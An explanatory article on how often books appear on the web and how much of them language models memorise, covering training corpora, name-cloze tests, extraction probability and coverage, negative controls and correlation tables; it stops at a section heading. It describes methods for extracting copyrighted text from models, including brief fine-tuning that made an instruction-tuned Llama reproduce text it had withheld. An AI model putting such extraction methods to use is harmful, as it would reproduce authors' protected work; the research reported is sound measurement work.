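# How popularity on the web shapes what language models memorise and how well they perform

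## How a language model comes to know a book

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from web pages, and the models retain traces of that text. A model can write out long stretches of a few very famous books, but it retains only faint traces of most books. How often a book's exact wording appears on the web (its web prevalence) is a rough guide to how well a model knows it. This matters to people who use language models to study literature or use literature to test the models.

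### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the system picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The function's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. These start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

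Training adjusts the model's weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a speech by Lady Catherine de Bourgh in chapter 31 of *Pride and Prejudice*, which begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model returns probabilities for the next word. The training program compares them with Austen's next word, "people", and changes the weights slightly to make "people" more probable after those three words. It does the same for "in" after "There are few people", and so on to the end of the passage, then moves to other texts. Some of these start the same way but continue differently, such as a Lemony Snicket line about ruined books that begins "There are few sights sadder".

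Developers want a model's weights to capture general patterns of language, but nothing in the training procedure limits them to general patterns. Given the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* up to "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a person can predict "foolishness" by remembering Dickens or by noticing that the sentence is built on opposites. Training strengthens a model's correct prediction whichever way the model reaches it. Some text can be predicted only from memory. Noam Chomsky made up "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of grammatical nonsense, so knowing English isn't enough to predict the rest of the sentence from its first word. Researchers cited by the Copyright Office gave that first word to Llama 3, a model from Meta. It assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word a probability above 90%, probably because its training text contained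 the sentence many times.

After training, a model can no longer access the text it trained on. It has only its weights and whatever is in the prompt. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, separated the two by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise *Pride and Prejudice* and 24 other classics both from the title and author's name alone and from the full text in the prompt. Only the first kind of summary relies entirely on the weights. Many chatbots also run a web search and add the results to the prompt, so a correct answer about a novel may not be evidence of what the weights contain.

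### Three ways into the training corpus

The training corpus is the text a model trains on. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the sources and proportions of the corpus for Meta's first LLaMA model, at a time when most developers did not publish theirs. Of the corpus's 1.4 trillion tokens, 82% came from two filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Books supplied 4.5%, the same share as Wikipedia. Training went through most of the web text about once and the books a little more than twice.

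A book enters a corpus most directly as a full copy. Project Gutenberg, a volunteer-run library, offers more than 70,000 out-of-copyright books, according to *YuLan* (2024), the technical paper on a Chinese open-source model trained on the collection. Project Gutenberg's page for Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* dates the free text to June 1998, mentions a second edition on the site, and showed 210,513 downloads over thirty days in the autumn of 2026.

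The copyrighted books in training data mostly came from pirated copies. In 2020 a programmer, Shawn Presser, released Books3, a copy of the contents of a private file-sharing site. It holds 196,640 books, most of them published in the previous twenty years, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) then included Books3 in a large public corpus of the same name. LLaMA, YuLan and the financial model BloombergGPT were all trained on Books3.

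Developers want books because they are long. The average Books3 file in the Pile is about 120 times as long as the average web page, and Gao and colleagues hoped such texts would help models keep track of distant context and tell coherent stories. They also gave books extra weight, so one full pass through the Pile goes over Books3 one and a half times and the Gutenberg books two and a half times. Touvron and colleagues suspected that LLaMA scored lower on a test of general knowledge because it was trained on too few books and academic papers. Developers can legally use public-domain books, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a collection of more than 130,000 of them from the Library of Congress, though it adds that developers badly want newer writing than the public domain offers.

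Even so, a single copy of *Pride and Prejudice*, which has about 122,000 words or some 165,000 tokens, would account for only about one in four million of LLaMA's training tokens if training went over it twice. Touvron and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from their book collections, so any large number of further copies had to come from elsewhere, most obviously the web.

A book also appears on the web as quotations. For *Speak, Memory*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) took ten-word strings from random passages of novels and searched for them online. Strings from books still in copyright turned up in scanned copies on archive.org, but also in reader reviews on Goodreads and Amazon and in notes and quizzes on the study sites Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. Because the passages were random rather than famous, a good deal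 of these novels must be on the web in excerpts.

A model probably can't memorise long passages from scraps alone. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers got leading models to reproduce hundreds of consecutive words from copyrighted books, and the longest passages were mostly missing from the big web corpora they searched. They took this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models had trained on complete pirated copies, though it is not conclusive because those corpora cover only part of the web.

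Finally, a corpus can contain summaries, reviews, encyclopedia entries and catalogue pages about a book without containing its text. Project Gutenberg's page for *Pride and Prejudice* gives the author, the year 1813 and a short account of Elizabeth Bennet, Mr. Darcy and the estate that can pass only to male heirs. A model whose only training text about the novel was that page could answer a fair number of exam questions about it without having trained on any of Austen's prose.

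### Membership, memorisation and knowledge about a work

Because a model can encounter a book in such different forms, "the model knows *Pride and Prejudice*" may mean at least three things. Lady Catherine's next sentence, "If I had ever learnt, I should have been a great proficient," illustrates the differences.

Membership means that the passage was in the training corpus. For LLaMA this is close to certain, since Meta trained it on Project Gutenberg. People outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4's corpus, so they have to infer membership from the model's behaviour, which computer scientists call membership inference.

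A model has memorised a passage when its weights store it closely enough for someone to recover it. Suppose a user types the speech as far as "If I had ever learnt" and the model continues, word for word, with "I should have been a great proficient". A match that short is weak evidence of memorisation, since a fluent guess might produce it, but a page of exact matches is much stronger evidence. Getting a model to output training text in this way is called extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) treats extraction as evidence of memorisation, not as the same thing. If long, distinctive text comes out, the weights must have held it, because the model has nowhere else to store it.

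AI companies have disputed this. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. Both descriptions can be true of most of the corpus and still have exceptions. If a model has learned exactly which fifty words follow another fifty, that statistical relationship is the same thing as the text.

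Extraction can also fail when the model has memorised the text. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on nine books. The base version reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly, while the version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions reproduced almost nothing from any of the nine. The researchers then trained that second version briefly on a few hundred passages from other books, and its score on *Alice* rose to around 90%. Those passages included none of *Alice*, so the weights must already have held the text.

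Knowledge about a work consists of facts, such as that Austen wrote the speech, that the novel appeared in 1813, and that Lady Catherine is Darcy's aunt. A model can state all of these without being able to finish a sentence quoted from the speech.

A book can be in a model's training corpus and leave hardly any recoverable text. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, which several of the models' developers had used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, though Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. Fame does not guarantee that a model will memorise a book either. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* but almost none of *Catch-22*, which is also famous.

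A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one. Two of the nine books that Ma and colleagues used were added to Project Gutenberg after Llama's training data ended, and Llama did badly on both, as expected. It did about as badly on two older books that almost nobody reads, *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought*. The researchers write that they cannot tell whether these two were missing from the training data or were included but too obscure for the model to memorise.

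### Where the question came from

Literary scholars were the first people who needed to know which novels a model had absorbed. Many of them measure features of fiction across hundreds or thousands of books, and some of these features are hard to measure by counting words. Ted Underwood's example is the passage of time. In 2017 he and two graduate students spent months reading roughly a thousand passages and estimated how much time passes in 250 words of each. They found that the span had been shrinking since the early eighteenth century.

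Underwood (2023), in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, had OpenAI's models estimate how much time passes in excerpts from fiction. Two human readers' estimates had correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Estimates from word-counting software correlated with the human estimates at 0.49, and GPT-4's did so at 0.68 on a sample of 121 passages. The experiment took a couple of days and cost $22. Underwood still thought it a bad idea for universities to depend on OpenAI, partly because scholars could not inspect the models.

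One of the passages he printed to show GPT-4 at work came from *Jane Eyre*. If GPT-4 trained on *Jane Eyre*, and on a century and a half of commentary about it, its performance on that passage may not carry over to a forgotten novel of the same year. This problem, called contamination, occurs when material from a test is also in the training corpus, and it can make the score overstate the model's ability. The usual remedy is to keep such material out of the test, but that requires knowing what the corpus contains, which is a problem with a closed model like GPT-4.

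To infer which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, Chang and colleagues hid a character's name in short passages from 571 works of fiction and asked the models to fill it in. The models did far better on some books than on others, broadly in line with how often the books' wording appears on the web. The researchers also saw why the difference between memorisation and knowledge about a work matters in practice. Scholars often want to date a text from its language. A model that dates a passage to 1813 may have weighed the vocabulary and syntax, or it may have recognised *Pride and Prejudice* and recalled the date, and scholars can't tell which from the answer alone.

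Underwood (2024) preferred models with open training data, but until those arrived he thought closed models were still reasonable for small trial experiments that avoided extremely famous books. In *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, he checked 25 books for a link between GPT-3.5's familiarity with a novel and how well it predicted the plot. He could measure none, but he called the sample too small to settle the matter.

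Much of the later evidence consists of Spearman correlations, written ρ (rho). A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings of the same books agree, such as a ranking by web prevalence and a ranking by how much of each book a model has memorised. It ranges from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Because only the ranks count, a single book with thousands of copies online cannot dominate the result.

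Chang and colleagues argue that models memorise more of the books that have many copies and quotations on the web, and therefore do better on tasks involving those books, including some that appear to require reading rather than recall. They conclude that tests based on famous books are misleading, because models will do worse on the great majority of books, which hardly anyone quotes. Researchers can check the claims about memorisation and task results by measurement, but a correlation between web copies and memorisation does not prove that the copies cause it. Whether a test is misleading also depends on what it is supposed to predict.

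## Measuring how much of a book a model has memorised

To rank books by how much of each a model has memorised, researchers need a score for every book. In 2023, Chang and colleagues scored books by having chatbots fill in a missing name. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues instead calculated how likely a model is to write the next fifty tokens of a book exactly as the author did. The name test works on any chatbot, but the calculation needs the probabilities a model gives to each token, which OpenAI did not release for ChatGPT or GPT-4 when Chang's team was working.

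### Guessing a missing name

A cloze test asks pupils to fill in a missing word. Chang and colleagues adapted it into a test called name cloze. They used a program to search their 571 works of fiction for passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other named entity, such as a second character or a town. They took 100 of these passages at random from each book and replaced the name with a blank. They told the model that it had seen the passage in training, whether or not it had, that the answer was a single proper name, and that it had to guess even if it was unsure. A book's name cloze accuracy is the share of its 100 names that the model gets right. Running every passage through both ChatGPT and GPT-4 cost about $400.

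In one passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man's name is hidden. After two or three heavy rains, he and his family go to the farm with baskets of seed-yams, hoes and machetes, and the planting begins. Almost any man's name would fit the grammar, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo".

As a baseline for guessing, the researchers calculated that always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%. One of them took the test under the same instructions, using only what was in each passage, and got 0%. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. The researchers found that novel in one of BERT's training sources, a collection that was supposed to hold free books by unpublished writers. GPT-4's 62% on *Pride and Prejudice* is too far above these baselines to be luck, so the model must have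 drawn on something it had learned about the novel.

A model can fill in a missing name without having memorised the sentence. Someone who had read only a plot summary of *Things Fall Apart* would know that it concerns a yam farmer called Okonkwo, and could get the passage right. Books with one dominant character are easier still, because a model that recognises the setting can give the same name every time. The "Mary" baseline doesn't measure this, since it shows how often one name is correct across all 571 books, not how often "Alice" is correct in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Chang and colleagues describe name cloze as a form of exact memorisation, but a high score seems to reflect a mixture of memorised wording and knowledge about the work.

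When ChatGPT or GPT-4 got a name wrong, it was more likely to offer a character from a book it had memorised than from one it had not. This tendency may add a few points to a model's scores on famous books. The scores are also imprecise because each is based on only 100 passages. If a model's true rate on a book is 50%, the sample could easily show anything from 40% to 60%, and the difference between scores of 2% and 4% means very little.

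### The probability of the next fifty tokens

Most earlier studies of extraction gave a model the start of a training passage, let it choose its most likely token at every step, and recorded only whether the result matched the original. But chatbots normally pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same prompt can produce the original text on one try and something else on the next. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how often the original would appear.

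They take a passage of 100 tokens and split it in half. The first 50 tokens are the prompt, and the quantity they want is the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 50. They write it p_z, where z stands for the passage. It is the product of fifty smaller probabilities:

p_z = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the author's actual next token, given all of the author's earlier tokens. The researchers feed in the whole passage once and read off the probability at each position, without having the model generate any text. They count only the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a continuation containing a token from outside those 40 gets a probability of zero.

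Because p_z is the product of 50 probabilities, it shrinks fast. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, which is far higher than most prose allows, p_z is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, p_z is about one in a quadrillion. A p_z that isn't tiny therefore means that the model gave the author's words a very high probability for 50 tokens in a row.

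Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p_z, the probability that a model given 50 tokens of the text will produce exactly the next 50, is at least 0.1%. At that threshold, a user who entered the same prompt a thousand times would expect to get the author's next 50 tokens about once, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token. Some passages far exceed the threshold. A version of the first LLaMA model had a p_z of about 35% for one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so roughly one attempt in three would reproduce it.

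### From single passages to a whole book

A few passages drawn at random could easily miss the parts of a book that a model has memorised, so Cooper and colleagues score a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character, from the beginning of the book to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters and yields about 27,000 passages. They use overlapping passages because outsiders rarely know where a developer cut a book into pieces for training, and trying many starting points gives the best chance of finding what the model has memorised.

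Extraction coverage reduces those thousands of probabilities to one number: the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one 50-token continuation whose p_z reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage falls as the threshold rises, as the figures below show for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data.

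| Model | Book | Coverage at p_z of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Before this, researchers usually drew random passages from a whole training collection and reported the share they could extract. That average can hide extensive memorisation of a single book. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, they could extract only about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from Books3, yet the same model's coverage of George Orwell's *1984* is effectively complete at the 0.1% threshold. At a threshold of 25%, where four attempts are enough on average, coverage is still 54%.

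Both results can hold because Books3 is so large. The average would be 0.6% if the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, but also if it had memorised about 1,200 books of equal length in full and nothing of the other 195,000. The truth is somewhere between, but much nearer to the second case than the average suggests. Companies defending copyright suits have cited such low rates to argue that memorisation is a rare bug. That may be a fair description of the collection, but it does not help Orwell's publisher, or a scholar who wants to know whether a particular novel is safe to use in a test.

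The 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested cannot replace the average either, because the researchers drew only 100 at random and picked the rest by hand, including well-known titles they suspected the models had memorised. Most of the 200 had coverage below 2% for Llama 3.1 70B.

High coverage doesn't mean that a model can recite a book unaided. Each of the thousands of prompts contains 50 tokens of the author's real text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The team tested unaided recitation on the first Harry Potter novel, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a nearly perfect copy from the opening words.

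### Checking against books the model cannot have seen

A fluent model might reproduce fifty tokens of an author's text by guessing well. To test for this, Cooper and colleagues ran negative controls, which are experiments on text that the model cannot have memorised, so any extraction would be a false positive.

The researchers used four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. In one, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations, which appear in many other places, exceeded the 0.1% threshold. The researchers then gave the model longer prompts, up to 800 tokens, to make it easier to reproduce the text. The most likely of the remaining passages, about 62,000 in all, had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, thirteen orders of magnitude below the threshold.

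Cooper and colleagues also ran the reverse control, with an older book and a model that had not trained on it. They tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They found extractable text in only four short stretches, which were famous quotations from other sources, including the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

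A passage above the 0.1% threshold is almost certainly memorised, but passages below it may be too. If the model never has more than a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of reproducing unseen text, a passage with a one-in-a-million chance also looks memorised, yet the 0.1% rule excludes it. The 2025 figures are therefore minimums.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replaced the single threshold with one for each book. They paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors that were published too late to be in Llama 3.1's training data. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The threshold for each earlier book was the highest probability that any passage of the later book reached. Before setting the thresholds, the team removed quotations from older works, such as the repeated lines from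 Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

The resulting thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By these thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of Coates's book, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only one passage from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, met the threshold, and the researchers do not consider this real evidence of memorisation.

Nobody could see most of this text by sampling, though. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. The team proposed reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that clears the threshold and can also be obtained in a realistic number of attempts. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* drops from 68.5% to 12.3%. Either number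 is a defensible answer to "how much of the book has Llama memorised?", depending on whether the question is about what the weights hold or what a user could get out of them.

Most classics can't be paired with an unseen book by the same author. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, will not write another Sherlock Holmes story. Researchers can instead compare the old stories with recent mysteries by other writers, or with recent English prose in general, but they have to say that the match is looser.

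### How long a match has to be

Claims of extraction now usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. Shorter matches raise too many false alarms because each additional word multiplies the number of possible sentences, so a short passage is more likely to match by chance.

Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the corpus closed. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model produced exactly the right next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so prediction without memorisation accounts for about 24% of the apparent extraction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to be in the training corpus.

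*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counts much shorter matches. The researchers compared each of a model's outputs with the entire book and marked every run of five or more consecutive words that the two shared, excluding phrases from the prompt. They pooled the results from 100 outputs per excerpt. A book's score is the share of its words marked at least once, and the highest scores were between 85% and 90%.

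Cooper and colleagues list this work among studies that claim extraction on evidence too weak to separate memorisation from predictability. Both sides accept that a match must be too long to occur by chance, but they disagree about whether five words is long enough. Five words are roughly seven tokens, fewer than the ten that already gave a false-alarm share of 24%. The counting method also allows more chances for coincidental matches than the Wikipedia experiment, where the model had to produce particular words at a particular point. A run of five words could match anywhere in the book, and the pool of output was about a hundred times as long as the book.

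*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* estimates how much chance contributes to its scores. Pairs of unrelated books scored an average of 0.90% against each other, and books scored an average of 11.10% against what the models had written for a different, unrelated book. The averages in the main experiments were about 35% for one group of books and 49% for the other, and the paper concludes that the scores reflect real memorisation.

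That conclusion is reasonable for the averages but weaker for individual books. Chance scores varied by several points from pair to pair, so a model may have memorised hardly any of a book that scores 15%. GPT-4o as OpenAI released it averaged 7.36%, below the chance level, and never produced a run longer than 26 words. The check is also lenient, because text that a model wrote for another novel will share fewer names and situations with the book than text that it wrote for the book itself. The true floor is therefore probably above 11%. Running the full procedure on books too recent to be in the models' training data would show how far above.

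The same researchers also report a verbatim match of more than 460 words, which is too long to be a coincidence. The percentages are harder to interpret, because a score of 50% could consist of long copied passages or thousands of short phrases.

Cooper and colleagues raise the same objection to name cloze, where the match is a single word. The objection has some force because Chang and colleagues did not test novels too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, so nobody knows what it would score on an unfamiliar book. But the length of a match matters only because long strings are hard to guess, and Chang's team chose names because they are hard to guess too. The objection is serious for a book on which a model scores 3%, but trivial for *Alice*, where GPT-4 got 98 names out of 100.

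### What the scores leave out

Extraction coverage counts only exact wording. If the model is certain to write "grey" where the book has "gray", p_z for that passage is zero. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five tokens of difference, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* extractable within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%. Prompts longer than 50 tokens increased the amount that could be extracted from most books, although some passages remained unextractable even at 800. The method suits models that simply continue a text, and Cooper and colleagues did not apply it to the chat versions that most people use.

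A model may also recognise a passage it can't reproduce. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *DE-COP* with multiple-choice questions. They had the chatbot Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each passage and asked a model which of the four versions was the original. Models tend to favour particular answer positions, so the researchers asked each question with the answers in all 24 possible orders. ChatGPT picked the original for nearly 80% of the passages from *The Hobbit*, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

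Models may sometimes pick out the real passage by telling a novelist's prose from Claude's paraphrases, without any memory of the novel. To account for this, Duarte and colleagues tested whether models scored significantly higher on each suspect book than on books from 2023 or later, which the models had not trained on. People did poorly at the same task on both old and new books. The comparison still assumes that recent books are as hard to tell from their paraphrases as older ones, and Tolkien's style may be easier to spot than that of a current thriller. A high score is stronger evidence that a book was in the training data than that its text can be recovered from the weights.

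None of these tests is designed to measure knowledge of plot and characters. Extraction coverage deliberately excludes it, consistent with a definition of memorisation by Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann that requires a near-exact copy, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026). A model could name all five Bennet sisters and the men three of them marry, and still have an extraction coverage of zero for *Pride and Prejudice*.

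Name cloze unintentionally measures some of this knowledge, since knowing who is in a novel helps a model fill in the blank. It is therefore poor evidence in a dispute over whether a model contains a copy of a book. This may be an advantage for a scholar worried about contamination, because a test that required fifty exact tokens could lead them to treat a novel as safe to use even though the model recognises its characters.

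## How closely memorisation follows popularity on the web

Name cloze accuracy and extraction coverage give each book a memorisation score. To find out whether popular books score higher, researchers also need a measure of popularity, which is harder to get. Chang and colleagues describe popularity as something like the number of times people have read a book worldwide, which nobody can count. Researchers count other things instead, and these counts don't always identify the same books as popular.

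### What each count captures

Chang and colleagues counted exact matches for their ten-word strings, ten from each novel, in Google, Bing, the Pile, and C4, a filtered collection of pages from Common Crawl. A book's score in each place is its average number of matches per string. One string from the first Harry Potter novel was "seemed to know where he was going, he was obviously". Other writers are unlikely to have put those common words in that order, so nearly all the matches should be copies or quotations of J.K. Rowling. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for the Harry Potter strings and 41 for those from *A Game of Thrones*.

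This measure comes closest to counting what a model may have trained on, but it is noisy. Google's totals are rough estimates, and a single string from a much-quoted passage can raise the average for a book's ten strings. Search engines also cover pages that a developer would have filtered out of a training corpus. Counts from the Pile don't measure popularity on the web alone, because it also contains Books3 and the Gutenberg books.

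Other researchers measure a book's popularity by its number of ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. The nine books that Ma and colleagues tested most closely range from *The Time Machine*, with 546,286 ratings, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with 413,400, down to *Rosin the Beau*, with 2, and three books with none. A rating count is a rough guide to how many people, or at least how many Goodreads users, have read a book, but it doesn't measure how often the book's text appears online. A recent thriller can have hundreds of thousands of ratings and hardly any copies on the open web.

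For books out of copyright, there are also download counts, which Project Gutenberg keeps for each book (*A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language*, 2018). *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), a study of the emotional shape of plots, lists Gutenberg books by downloads, starting with *Alice* at 17,366, *Frankenstein* at 11,699 and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* at 9,454. GPT-4's name cloze accuracy on the three falls in the same order, at 98%, 65% and 58%, though three books can't establish much. Downloads measure demand for a free copy from one site, so they leave out people who read the paperback, and they don't exist for most novels of the past century.

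Chang and colleagues used bestseller lists as a measure of sales, taking 95 of their 571 works from those of the *New York Times* and *Publishers Weekly* between 1924 and 2020. A book on such a list sold many copies within a short period, but people may not have read or quoted it since. Researchers who study poetry have used anthologies, which depend on editors' judgement and, indirectly, on what teachers assign.

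### Where in-copyright novels turn up online

Chang and colleagues also recorded which sites their matches for in-copyright novels came from, and these ten supplied the most:

| Domain | Matches | Kind of site |
|---|---|---|
| archive.org | 337 | Scanned books and other archived files |
| academia.edu | 257 | Papers that academics upload |
| goodreads.com | 234 | Reader reviews and favourite quotations |
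| coursehero.com | 197 | Study notes |
| quizlet.com | 181 | Flashcards and quizzes |
| litcharts.com | 148 | Study guides |
| fliphtml5.com | 124 | Documents that users publish |
| genius.com | 118 | Annotated lyrics and other texts |
| amazon.com | 109 | Shop pages and reviews |
| issuu.com | 98 | Documents that users publish |

Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts together account for 526 of these 1,803 matches, or 29%. A LitCharts guide goes through a novel chapter by chapter, quoting it along the way, so many of the book's sentences end up on the web even if nobody has posted the full text. Chang and colleagues reason that syllabuses determine which books get flashcards and study guides, and so indirectly which books become prominent online and probably in training corpora. They cite the critic John Guillory, who argued in 1993 that educational institutions shape the literary canon.

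Their list of the in-copyright books that GPT-4 scored highest on fits this idea. GPT-4 scored 43% on *Lord of the Flies*, 30% on *Things Fall Apart*, 27% on *Fahrenheit 451*, and 25% on both *Their Eyes Were Watching God* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. All five are common classroom texts. It scored 18% on *Gone with the Wind*, a huge bestseller that schools seldom assign. This is only a hint, since the study did not count syllabuses, and books that schools assign are usually well known for other reasons too.

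### Web matches and GPT-4's scores

Chang and colleagues then used Spearman correlations to compare their match counts with GPT-4's name cloze accuracy on each book. They split the 571 works at 1928 because, at the time of the study, American copyright had generally expired on books published before that year.

| Published | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
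| After 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

All eight correlations are too large to be chance. Those for older books are strong and nearly the same whichever search engine or web corpus supplies the counts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. By that measure, Google's counts account for about 55% of the variation in GPT-4's scores on older books and about 14% on later ones. A person can learn a fair amount from a few searches about whether GPT-4 has memorised a particular Victorian novel, but much less about a novel from 1985.

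The books for which the study gives Google averages also show how slowly the scores rise with the number of matches:

| Book | Average Google results | GPT-4 name cloze accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 3,074 | 76% |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 2,590 | 98% |
| *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* | 1,100 | 61% |
| *Anne of Green Gables* | 279 | 54% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 92 | 48% |
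| *A Game of Thrones* | 41 | 27% |

*Harry Potter* has 33 times as many matches as *The Hunger Games*, but its score is only just over 50% higher. A Spearman correlation doesn't capture this difference in scale because it uses only the books' rankings, not the distances between them. The six books are the researchers' own examples, so their match counts and scores agree more closely than those in the full set.

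Chang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation for later books partly to the smaller number of copies online. The name cloze test probably contributes too, because it uses only 100 passages per book. GPT-4's fiftieth-highest score among the roughly 480 later books is 7%, so about nine in ten scored 7% or less. A book with a true rate of 4% could easily score anywhere from 1% to 8%. The ranking of these low-scoring books is therefore mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The true correlation between web prevalence and memorisation for in-copyright books may be stronger than 0.37.

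The low figure for the Pile may have another cause. Books3 would normally supply one copy of a modern novel, and all Books3 titles are repeated equally in training, so the number of matches may vary too little between modern novels to rank them well. Gutenberg classics also appear in reprints, collected editions and quotations throughout the Pile, which would explain why the Pile gives the highest correlation of all for older books.

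### Bestsellers, fantasy and neglected novels

The figures below give GPT-4's and ChatGPT's average name cloze accuracy on different kinds of books, which makes web prevalence easier to interpret. Always guessing the most common name would score 0.6%.

| Group of books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
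| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Although many people bought each of these 95 bestsellers, GPT-4 scored barely higher on them than on Pulitzer nominees, and about a seventh as high as on science fiction and fantasy. Commercial success in the year of publication is evidently a poor guide to what a model memorises, since people who buy a novel for light reading do not usually type out passages from it afterwards. GPT-4 scored 11% on Irving Stone's *The Agony and the Ecstasy*, which topped the American bestseller lists in 1961, and 22% on William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, a science fiction novel with fewer readers who discuss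 it much more.

The table shows that sales and memorisation diverge. It only suggests that sales and web prevalence also diverge, and the correlation of about 0.4 for modern books leaves room for other explanations. Still, the simplest explanation is that most old bestsellers have rarely been quoted online, and that the exceptions, such as *The Da Vinci Code* at 26%, are still widely circulated.

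The score for science fiction and fantasy probably overstates how much text the models have memorised. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, found many invented words in the test passages, such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles", that identify a book without being names. A model trained on discussions of Harry Potter can use these words to guess that the missing name is Harry, Ron or Hermione, even if it hasn't memorised the passage. A crime novel set in an ordinary city doesn't contain such clues.

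Two groups of particular interest to literary scholars are at the bottom of the table. One is 101 novels by Black authors, drawn from the Black Book Interactive Project, a digital collection, and from winners of an award given by Black American librarians. GPT-4 scored 1.7% on these, not far above what it would get by always giving the same answer. It did much better on some individual novels by African and African American writers, including *Things Fall Apart*, *Their Eyes Were Watching God*, *The Color Purple* (10%) and *Beloved* (9%), which are also among the most widely taught. A researcher who tested GPT-4 on *Beloved* would overestimate how well it does on the rest of the group.

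### Other models and the 200 books

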